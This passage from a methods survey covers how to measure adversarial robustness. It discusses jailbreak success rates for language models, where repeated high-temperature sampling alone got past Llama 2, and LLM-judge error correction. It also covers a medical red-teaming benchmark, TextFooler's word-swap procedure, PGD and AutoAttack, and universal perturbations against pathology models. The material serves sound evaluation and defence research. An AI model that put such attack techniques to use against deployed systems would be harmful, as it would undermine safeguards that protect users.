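The table gives the average RED of untargeted attacks over the study's eight datasets. Each dataset's score is an average over 16 combinations of r and ε.

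| Model | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM | 33.05 | 2.24 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not run | 1.35 |
| Chronos | Not run | 0.43 |

TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable model, although it had the lowest or joint-lowest clean error on five of the eight datasets. TimeMoE looks the most robust under PGD, but SimBA did more damage to it than PGD on every dataset, so PGD must have missed much better attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's gating, which sends each input through only some parts of the network, disrupts the gradients. That would be gradient masking, and the PGD figure shouldn't be taken as evidence of robustness.

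The missing entries also limit comparison. Chronos was tested only with SimBA, so its 0.43 is not comparable with UniTS's 0.47 under PGD. UniTS would look seven times as robust if it had also been tested only with SimBA.

Zhang and colleagues warn that RED can overstate an attack's effect when a model's clean error is very low. In their US births data, for example, TimesFM had the highest RED of the six models under SimBA, 3.16, compared with 2.50 for TabPFN-TS. But its clean error was only 0.02, compared with 0.10 for TabPFN-TS, so the errors after the attack were roughly 0.08 and 0.35. TimesFM still made much better forecasts, despite its higher RED. They therefore also plot absolute error against the budget, the forecasting version of a robustness curve.

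Small denominators don't explain TimesFM's results under PGD. On the sales data, its clean error was 0.80 and its RED was 45.28, which implies that after the attack its forecasts missed by about 37 times the size of the sales themselves.

The same denominator affects the targeted attacks. PGD closed 58% of the gap between TimesFM's forecast and its mirror image, and 80% of the gap to the stronger of two drifts. When the target differed from the original forecast only in the last quarter, RED for UniTS was about −6, so its forecast ended up about seven times as far from the target as it began. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local changes are harder to force than global ones. They are probably right, but a target that differs in only a few steps also starts out close to the forecast, so any change the attack causes elsewhere in the forecast produces a large negative score.

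Another result also depends on how the budget is defined. With r = 0.5, lengthening the history from 128 to 512 steps increased the forecast error under PGD more than sevenfold. Because r is the fraction of steps the attacker can change, the longer history also let the attacker change 256 steps instead of 64. Keeping that number fixed would show how much of the increase comes from the longer history itself.

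### One try or the best of many

The same request to a language model can succeed on one try and fail on the next. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attacker reaches a goal. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the evaluator draws from, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries. Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and both are valid measurements. Chouldechova and colleagues find that well-known studies of attacks on language models make comparisons equivalent to comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

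In one of these studies, a method that varies the model's sampling settings had an ASR of 0.89, and a gradient-based method called GCG had 0.31. The sampling method drew 392 responses per request and in effect counted a success if any of them succeeded. GCG got one response. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. A request that fails 99 times out of 100 counts as almost certain to succeed, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 doesn't show which method is better. For a closer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG on the best of 392 of the altered requests it generates along the way.

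They then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses per request at each setting. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. To see how one rate can rise without the other, suppose that two of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate is then 20% for both a single try and the best of 49. If each of the ten requests instead has a 20% chance of success on each try, the single-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. Higher temperatures gave many requests that had no chance of success a small chance on each try, which made at least one success in 49 tries more likely.

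This suggests that any elaborate attack should beat the baseline of sending the unaltered request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature and got an ASR of 0.83. In a large comparison of 17 attack methods, each also with about 50 tries, the best method had reached 0.88 on this model and most were below 0.6. The judges differed, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves little evidence that most of the 17 methods contribute anything beyond extra tries.

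Both rates are valid. The single-try rate describes a casual user, and the best-of-many rate describes someone who keeps trying. Another common figure is the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. If one attack works only on half the goals and another only on the other half, this figure is 50%, while choosing the right attack for each goal gives 100%. Published papers have used the name "Top-1" for both the 50% and the 100% figure.

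The number of attempts is a budget like ε, so an evaluator can plot ASR against it. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested nine language models with up to five rounds of attack, in which a second model adapted each new request to the earlier answers. After one round, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B had the lowest ASR, 53.3%, compared with 59.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. After five rounds, their order had reversed, with Nemotron at 95.9% and Qwen at 80.1%. The other seven models all finished between 98.3% and 99.5%, so ASR barely distinguishes them, the same problem that arises when every classifier scores near zero. A second score, which weights each harmful answer by severity, does separate these models, but its weights (one third, two thirds and one) and the credit it gives for a safe alternative answer are choices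 made by Dimino and colleagues.

The attack goals also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another team had classed as violations of a developer's policy on political activities. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety. Comparing success rates between categories of harm is also flawed, because nobody has matched the difficulty of requests across categories.

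### When the judge makes mistakes

The judge of a generated answer, whether a person, a rule or a model, makes mistakes. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises (its true positive rate), and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes (its false positive rate). The expected ASR for one try per goal is then

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

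Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, both with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The systems nevertheless score 0.60 and 0.46. The figures follow if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two:

| | System with the higher score | System with the lower score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real successes among 100 attacks | 50 | 50 |
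| Successes the judge recognises | 45 (TPR 0.90) | 38 (TPR 0.76) |
| Failures it counts as successes | 15 (FPR 0.30) | 8 (FPR 0.16) |
| Reported ASR | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Using the same judge for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison, even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same for all of them. In one published case, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put the ASR at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%, respectively.

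Repeated tries make false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50. Part of the 0.83 for repeated sampling could come from such errors, especially since a high temperature can produce garbled text that a judge misclassifies.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for α. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

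α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both systems in the example then score 0.5, since (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5. The evaluator has to estimate TPR and FPR from a human-labelled sample, ideally a separate one for each model and each attack.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak, because TPR and FPR are then close together and dividing by their small difference magnifies every error (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction can recover a true rate from a judge that flags nothing. Even with a usable judge, the result may be inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects the two sides of one comparison separately and gets an interval for the difference of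 −0.146 to +0.197, which is too wide to tell which side is higher.

### The scoring of a medical benchmark

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAS, a red-teaming benchmark that tests language models for robustness, privacy, bias and false medical statements. Its best-known result is from the robustness test on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Models with a median score of 86% before the attacks then gave wrong answers to a median of 94% of the questions they had answered correctly.

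To get this figure, Pan and colleagues sampled 100 correctly answered questions for each of 16 models. An attacking model then edited each question for up to five rounds, stopping at the first wrong answer. It used a fixed set of six tools, which could, for example, add irrelevant details or a misleading suggestion.

The 94% is therefore a relative drop under the best of up to five attacks. OpenAI's o4-mini had the smallest drop, 69%. But each model was tested on its own 100 questions, and a weak model's correct answers probably include more easy ones. A model with low medical accuracy could also have a low failure rate on the few questions it answers correctly. Multiplying the share of questions on which a model did not fail by its clean accuracy would estimate its robust accuracy, which is what a hospital would want to know. Testing all 16 models on questions they all answer correctly would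 make the failure rates easier to compare.

Some of the failures may have little to do with the six tools. Before attacking, Pan and colleagues changed the instructions to tell the models that several options can be correct, instead of only one. This change alone cut the scores of three models by more than 35%. Since they appear to have selected the questions under the original instruction, the new wording probably accounts for part of those models' failures.

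Half of the tools also change the correct answer. One of them reverses the question, so that the model must name every option that does not apply, and an incomplete list counts as wrong. This tool was the most damaging, with an average success rate of 60%. However, a reversed question is harder than the original and is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Testing physicians on the same edited questions would show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the added difficulty.

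DAS handles judging better than most. Its MedQA test needs no judge because MedQA has an answer key, but editing a question can make the key wrong. Two physicians checked 100 edited questions from each of three tools. They found 96% and 97% valid for two of the tools, and 86% for the one that adds answer options. Because one wrong answer in five rounds counts as a failure, even a modest share of invalid questions can inflate the failure total.

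For the other tests, Pan and colleagues compared their automated judges with physicians. The privacy judge agreed with the physicians on 186 of 200 responses. The detector of false medical statements was right only 81.9% of the time. Pan and colleagues corrected its results with the formula above, but they used the same error rates for all 15 models in that test. Those rates may not hold for newer models, because the faulty answers in the calibration data apparently came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the good ones from a collection of vetted ideal responses.

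They also repeated the whole MedQA attack three times on each of three models. The failure rate was 77.3% for o3, 90.3% for Qwen3 and 99.7% for MedGemma, with standard deviations of 2.5 points or less. Many papers that publish attacks don't report repeated runs like these.

### How much of a difference is chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a different score. If a model withstands attack on a share p of n independent inputs, the standard error of that share is

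SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side. For a robust accuracy of 45% on 1,000 sequences, the interval runs from about 42% to 48%. Near 0% or 100% this approximation breaks down. Three models in the MedQA test failed on all 100 questions, which would give a standard error of zero. Pan and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which remains sensible in such cases and runs from 96.3% to 100%.

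An interval of this kind covers only the uncertainty from the choice of inputs. It doesn't cover the possibility that the attack was too weak, so for a classifier it surrounds an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack failed, the figure is wrong even when the interval is narrow.

Comparing two models on the same inputs gives much more precise results than comparing their averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends scoring the difference dᵢ between the models on each input and computing

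SE of the difference = √(Var(dᵢ) / n)

If two models have 45% and 42% robust accuracy on the same 1,000 sequences, treating the results as separate samples gives a difference of 3 points, give or take 4.3, which could easily be chance. But if both models withstand the attack on 400 sequences, only the better one on 50, only the weaker one on 20, and neither on 530, their results differ on just 70 sequences. A paired analysis then shows a clear difference of 3 points, give or take 1.6. DAS can't use this method on MedQA because its models were tested on different questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to more than two models.

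These formulas assume that the inputs are independent, but in specialised fields they often aren't. Several slides can come from one patient, and many forecasting windows from one series, as do all the US births windows in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Altered versions of the same DNA sequence aren't independent either. If all ten versions of each of 100 sequences always succeed or fail together, treating the 1,000 results as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The remedy is to resample whole patients, series or sequences when estimating the error, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

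Comparing many models also risks mistaking chance differences for real ones. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about six pairs would appear to differ even if all the models were equally robust. Pan and colleagues correct for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. In the MedQA test, 31 of the 120 pairs still differ significantly, but the 8-point gap between o4-mini in first place and o3 in second is not significant. When Pan and colleagues attacked the six best models on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions, they found no significant differences (p = 0.43). Printing those six in order of their scores would suggest a ranking that the data don't support.

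### Averaging ranks

Benchmarks with several datasets often rank the models on each one and average the ranks, which avoids adding up scores on different scales but discards the size of every difference. In the time-series study, Chronos has a better average rank than Moirai under SimBA (2.4 against 2.75) because it has the lower RED on five of the eight datasets. Yet Moirai has the lower average RED (0.40 against 0.43). Chronos's lead on the electricity data is 0.01 and Moirai's lead on the births data is 0.72, but each moves the average rank by the same amount.

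An average rank also depends on which other models are compared. Removing TimeMoE from the table would improve Moirai's average rank from 2.75 to 2.6 and leave Chronos's unchanged. In other tables, adding or removing one model can reverse the order of two others.

Averaging RED directly is also flawed, because datasets with tiny clean errors can dominate the result. The births data alone account for a third of Chronos's total. A benchmark can avoid both problems by publishing each dataset's score with its interval, and calling one model more robust than another only if the paired differences have the same sign on most datasets. Chronos and Moirai would then probably count as tied.

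## Choosing the standard attacks

The forecaster TimeMoE looked robust under PGD but not under SimBA, so a benchmark that ran only PGD would have rated it robust. A benchmark therefore needs a set of attacks that together expose as many weaknesses as possible within the compute budget. Most candidate attacks come from work on photographs or English text and rely on properties that DNA, tables and signals may lack.

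### Attacks that follow the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the whole input in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

J is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the correct label y, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the input. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a logistic regression, no other change within that budget raises the loss more. FGSM increased the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the step is only a guess, because the gradient may point in a different direction a short distance from x. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that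 FGSM is designed for speed rather than to find the best possible change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the candidate to the nearest point of the perturbation set if a step has left it. With a pixel budget, projecting means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*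 (2025) still calls PGD arguably the most widely used attack of this kind.

PGD can also fail for avoidable reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame its fixed step size and its usual loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), first computes an ordinary PGD step z and then mixes in a quarter of the previous movement:

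x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + 0.75 (z − x_t) + 0.25 (x_t − x_{t−1}))

APGD sets its own step size with the same halving schedule that CAPGD uses for tabular data. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch lets it explore with large steps, and each time it halves the step size, it returns to the best point found so far. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 image classifiers.

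That loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 10, 6 and 2, which makes it about 98% sure of the first. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of its decisions, but the computer now rounds p to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

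DLR = −(z_y − highest score among the other classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals −4/8 = −0.5 with or without the multiplication. The choice of loss can matter a great deal. One classifier kept 79.7% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.2% against a version with DLR.

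### Attacks that only query the model

A query-only attack works without gradients. The simplest form, random search, proposes a random change within the perturbation set, runs the model, and keeps the change if it lowers the correct label's score relative to the others. It repeats this until the prediction flips or the queries run out. Square Attack is an efficient version for images that changes square patches of pixels. It needs the model's scores because the predicted label usually stays the same until the last change, so the label alone can't show which earlier changes helped.

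Attacks on text replace the random proposals with informed ones. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe TextFooler, which works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls.
2. Start with the word whose deletion mattered most, ignoring words such as "the" and "when".
3. List up to 50 near-synonyms, and keep those that are the same part of speech and that a separate model rates as preserving the meaning of the sentence.
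4. Try them all. If any flips the prediction, return the one that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise keep the one that lowers confidence most and go on to the next word.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy at classifying film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%. BERT is a Google language model that learned to fill in missing words and was then fine-tuned for this task. The attack changed 6.1% of the words and used 1,134 queries per review on average.

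*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) measures each word's importance by masking it instead of deleting it, and uses BERT to suggest replacements. On the same reviews, the attack reduced accuracy to 11.4%, with 4.4% of the words changed and 454 queries. BERT suggests words that fit the context, but they aren't necessarily synonyms. In "I like the cat", for example, "dog" fits just as well. The attack therefore leaves the original word visible when BERT suggests replacements, and for sentiment tasks it uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

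These precautions don't seem to be enough. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) combined human ratings of single substitutions with a probabilistic analysis of four word-substitution attacks. It concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks it analysed did not preserve meaning. Much of the measured fragility therefore came from invalid inputs, as it did for TextFooler in DecisionRobust.

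### What breaks on DNA, tables and signals

FGSM and PGD require inputs that can change by small amounts. A DNA model converts each token into a list of numbers, which a gradient attack can shift slightly, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any token. Rounding it to the nearest real token often undoes the attack. The gradient can still help rank possible token swaps, which the attack can then test by running the model.

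Suppose a tokeniser splits the promoter fragment GCTATAAAAGGC into GCTA, TAAAA and GGC. Replacing the middle token with TAA changes only one token, but it deletes two letters and shifts everything after them. The tokeniser may also split the shortened sequence differently, so the model would receive tokens that the attack never tested. An attack on DNA should therefore edit letters and run the tokeniser again after every edit.

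None of TextFooler's filters work on DNA, which has no thesaurus or parts of speech. BERT-ATTACK is easier to adapt, because a DNA model trained to fill in missing tokens can suggest replacements. But these are only sequences that commonly occur in that context, and they may function differently in a cell from the ones they replace. The DLR loss also needs adapting for a promoter classifier, which has two classes, because the loss requires at least three and its commonly used targeted version requires at least four. The difference between the two class scores can replace it.

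The rules that link columns are the main obstacle in tabular data. Square Attack also loses its advantage there, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being related and the order of columns is usually arbitrary.

Signals are the closest to images, and PGD runs on them with few changes. However, a forecast has no classes, so the attack must use forecast error as its loss. The sign step also tends to push values to the edge of the budget, which can leave a jagged line in a smooth temperature record. A different projection often fixes this. The attack on GenCast, for example, subtracted the mean and rescaled the noise instead of clipping. Changing the projection is probably the best way to build a domain's limits into PGD when the projection takes little compute. Projecting loan records takes more, so CAPGD relies on penalties.

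### Why AutoAttack became the default for images

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack in 2020.

| Component | How it searches | Fixed settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient towards any wrong label | 100 steps from one start |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Follows the gradient towards one chosen wrong label at a time | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
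| Targeted FAB | Uses gradients to find the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong label | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
| Square Attack | Random search using the scores | 5,000 queries |

The user has nothing to tune in AutoAttack. APGD adjusts its step size automatically, FAB and Square Attack have few settings, and Croce and Hein fixed the remaining settings for all models and datasets. Developers of a defence therefore can't weaken the test by choosing a bad step size, by accident or on purpose.

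Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining classifier, it was within 0.03 points of the published figure. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

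RobustBench, the leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues, then made AutoAttack its standard evaluation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

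AutoAttack is reliable partly because RobustBench excludes the models on which it would fail. The leaderboard doesn't accept classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, whose predictions involve randomness, or which run an optimisation procedure for each input. Chronos, which sorts values into bins, would probably fail the gradient requirement. If a warning flag indicates that AutoAttack may be unreliable on an accepted model, the organisers run additional attacks adapted to that model.

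The package also has no version for budgets that count changed pixels, the nearest image equivalent of letter swaps, and it can't use extra compute. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites criticism that the package's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that beat the package on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Combining attacks input by input

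Suppose a model classifies 1,000 sequences correctly. One attack makes it fail on the first 400 and another on the next 400. The average success rate is 40%, but together the attacks break 80% of the sequences. Only the 80% matters, because an input isn't robust if any attack succeeds on it.

If both attacks had broken the same 400 sequences, the average would still be 40%, and so would the combined rate. Published averages don't show whether attacks broke the same sequences or different ones, so a benchmark has to record the result of every attack on every input.

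The table shows the accuracy that four image classifiers from Croce and Hein's study kept under each attack.

| Classifier | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | Average of the four | Worst case per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, first | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| Photographs, second | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% | 40.2% |
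| Photographs, third | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Digits, by Mądry and colleagues | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 88.5% |

The third photograph classifier has 0% robust accuracy, but averaging would give 31.3%. For the first classifier, the combined figure is about two percentage points below that of the best single attack, because the attacks succeed on partly different images. This classifier's 18.5% fell further when Croce and colleagues added starting points.

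Combining attacks also saves compute. AutoAttack runs its components in sequence and passes on only the inputs that no earlier attack has succeeded on. Their order affects how much compute is needed but not the result.

This shortcut is risky when some altered inputs may be invalid. If the first attack turns a promoter into a non-promoter and the benchmark counts this as a success, it never tries the second attack on that sequence, even though the second attack might have found a valid alteration. The benchmark should therefore check that an altered input is valid before it skips the remaining attacks. Otherwise, each added attack adds its own invalid successes to the total.

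All the attacks must also use the same perturbation set. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when the attacks use different distance measures. That worst case is worth reporting, but in a separate column, because it gives the attacker more freedom than any single budget allows.

### Building a counterpart for DNA and tables

CAA, the combined attack on tabular data, already has AutoAttack's basic structure, but the results for RLN showed that CAA's standard search can be too short. Newer work on tabular data includes the attack benchmark *TabAttackBench* (2025) and *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026). No package for discrete or constrained data seems to have the standing that AutoAttack has for images.

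*Adversarial Frontiers* describes how to build a standard package of attacks. The method starts with a pool of attacks and records the smallest successful change that each one finds for every input. The best result for each input is used to draw a robustness curve for the whole pool. The algorithm then builds a package that needs fewer model calls. At each step, it gives more calls to the attack that most narrows the gap between the package's curve and the pool's curve per extra call.

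The study used 17 image classifiers to choose its packages and 13 others to test them. The packages' average closeness to the pool's curve differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per input, the packages matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 10 to 13 of the 13 test classifiers, depending on the distance measure.

The same procedure would work with a pool of letter-swapping or rule-respecting attacks. But the score is relative to the pool, so the package can still score 100% if every attack in the pool misses the same weakness.

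For DNA, a benchmark can check its attacks against an exhaustive search of single-letter substitutions. If the search finds 200 test sequences where one substitution fools the model, and an attack finds only 150 of them, the attack misses a quarter of the vulnerable sequences.

Exhaustive search is impossible with five swaps, but a greedy attack on a sequence of 300 letters needs at most 900 + 897 + 894 + 891 + 888 = 4,470 model calls. It tries every single swap, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. Because a greedy attack misses pairs of swaps that do damage only together, the package also needs a search that keeps several candidates at each step, such as a genetic search. Every attack in the package should edit letters, obey the same validity rules and use fixed settings that the designers chose on one group of models and confirmed on another.

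### Checks that expose a weak attack

A low success rate can mean a robust model or a poor attack. A few inexpensive checks help to tell them apart.

With an unlimited budget, the attack should succeed on every input. An attacker who may change every letter can replace a promoter with a sequence that the model already labels as a non-promoter. If the attack still fails on some sequences, it has a bug or a weak search, unless the model gives every input the same label. For tables, the evaluator should remove the distance limit and unlock the features that normally can't change, because keeping them fixed may make some inputs impossible to flip. This check doesn't measure the model's robustness, because the correct labels of the altered inputs have changed too.

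Running an attack for more steps should never raise the measured robust accuracy. If it does, the attack may be returning its last candidate instead of its best one. If accuracy is still falling at the final step, the attack needs more steps. A flat curve is only weak evidence that the attack is strong enough, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off at a robust accuracy well above what the best attack reaches.

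A black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box attack under the same limits, because an attacker who can read the weights could also run the black-box attack. As expected, Mądry and colleagues' photograph classifier was 46% accurate under their strongest white-box attack and 64% accurate under transfer attacks from other models.

The opposite pattern is a warning sign, and it appeared in the first FGSM study. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples. Its error rate was 17.9% under direct attack but 19.6% on examples made with the original model. The gap is small, but *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that later work found the same pattern in FGSM-trained models and traced it to gradient masking.

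Square Attack likewise did more damage than any of AutoAttack's gradient attacks on eight of nine digit classifiers, including the one by Mądry and colleagues. Their conjecture about PGD may still hold for gradient attacks, but a model that withstands those attacks can fail against random search. The attacks used unequal compute, with 5,000 queries for Square Attack and about 200 forward and backward passes for APGD with cross-entropy. The evaluator should therefore give the gradient attack more steps and restarts before blaming gradient masking.

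Random changes of the same size provide a final check. If they do as much damage as the attack, the search has contributed nothing.

### Perturbations made once and reused

All the attacks described so far compute a new change for each input and each model. It takes less computation to create one change, or one set of altered inputs, and reuse it on many models.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed a single noise pattern that they could add to any image of stained tissue. They used 900 images of colorectal tissue, 100 from each of nine classes, and one model, UNI2-h. A version of PGD adjusted the pattern until the model's internal representation of each altered image differed as much as possible from that of the original. No pixel could change by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is two and a half times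 the common limit for photographs. The computation took about 13 minutes on one graphics card.

Wang and colleagues tested the pattern on tissue from patients who weren't in the training data, with a simple classifier on top of each foundation model. UNI2-h's accuracy fell to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. The pattern also reduced Virchow2's accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.42% to 48.69%, although the researchers hadn't used either model to make it. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect on any of the seven models. On tumour images from a different collection, the pattern lowered the models' accuracy by about 20%.

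They also computed patterns for single images and for single tissue classes. Clean accuracy was 97.37%.

| Pattern | Accuracy on the images used to make it | Accuracy on new images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One for each image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One for each tissue class | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| One for all images | 14.10% | 12.27% |

The universal pattern is most useful to an attacker who can't see the images in advance, such as someone who has tampered with a scanner's software. But testing with it overestimates robust accuracy, because the model got every image wrong when each was attacked separately.

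Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked models that read a medical image and write a diagnosis. They altered 1,000 images, including X-rays, MRI scans and skin photographs. A segmentation model marked the region that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack changed only ten patches of background, by at most 16/255 per pixel. Over 300 steps, the attack made the patches resemble a false diagnosis, as measured by four public image models, while a second objective drew attention away from the diagnostic region. Ghosh and colleagues then gave the altered images to six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

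A GPT-4 judge scored how much each model's findings for the attacked image differed from its findings for the original. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL, where the best of five earlier attacks scored 0.69, and 0.68 on the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision, where the best earlier attack scored 0.62. Lowering the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 4/255 reduced its score on QwenVL from 0.74 to 0.43.

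These results show that altered images can transfer to models the attacker has never seen, but the exact figures should be treated with caution. The judge measures how much a report changed, so correcting a wrong report could also count as a success. A control with random noise in the same patches would show how much reports vary anyway. According to the text, the attack nearly doubled the best rival's combined score for success and image similarity on GPT-5. In the main table, however, the attack scored 0.41 and a rival scored 0.33, an improvement of about a quarter. The ultrasound results for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision are labelled "predicted", so they may not be measurements.

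The claim that the changes are imperceptible is also doubtful. Three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images 3.5 on average, on a scale where 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still interpretable, and 5 means the image is indistinguishable from the original.

Reusable perturbations are practical for a benchmark because they need one model call per input, every laboratory can test identical files, and they work on models available only through a company's interface. They are also a good way to catch obvious fragility.

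A model that withstands reused perturbations may still fail against an attack computed for it. Rankings based on reused perturbations are also biased, because they partly measure how similar each model is to the one used to compute the perturbations. Prov-GigaPath's 48.69% may reflect greater robustness than Virchow2's, or only less similarity to UNI2-h. Wang and colleagues reduced this dependence by switching among several models while computing the perturbation. Its effect on models outside that set became more even, but was still weaker than on models in the set. A fair ranking would therefore use a direct attack on each model and report transfer results separately.

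A published pattern also loses its value as a test once developers train on it, since a model can learn to ignore that pattern and remain vulnerable to others. For DNA, a universal edit may not be valid, because changing the tenth letter of every sequence could be harmless in one promoter and destroy the TATA box in another.

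## Testing defences on equal terms

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most defences for image classifiers into three families: training the model to classify adversarial examples correctly, detecting and rejecting them, and cleaning the input before the model receives it. Certified methods, which come with a proof of robustness, are a fourth. A benchmark should include at least one defence of each kind, along with an undefended model fine-tuned on the same data.

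### The baseline defences

Adversarial training is the usual starting point. Mądry and colleagues wrote its objective as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of J(f_θ(x′), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, S(x) for the perturbation set around x, and J for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, the developer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of training data and then updates the weights on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Ten attack steps make each update cost about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

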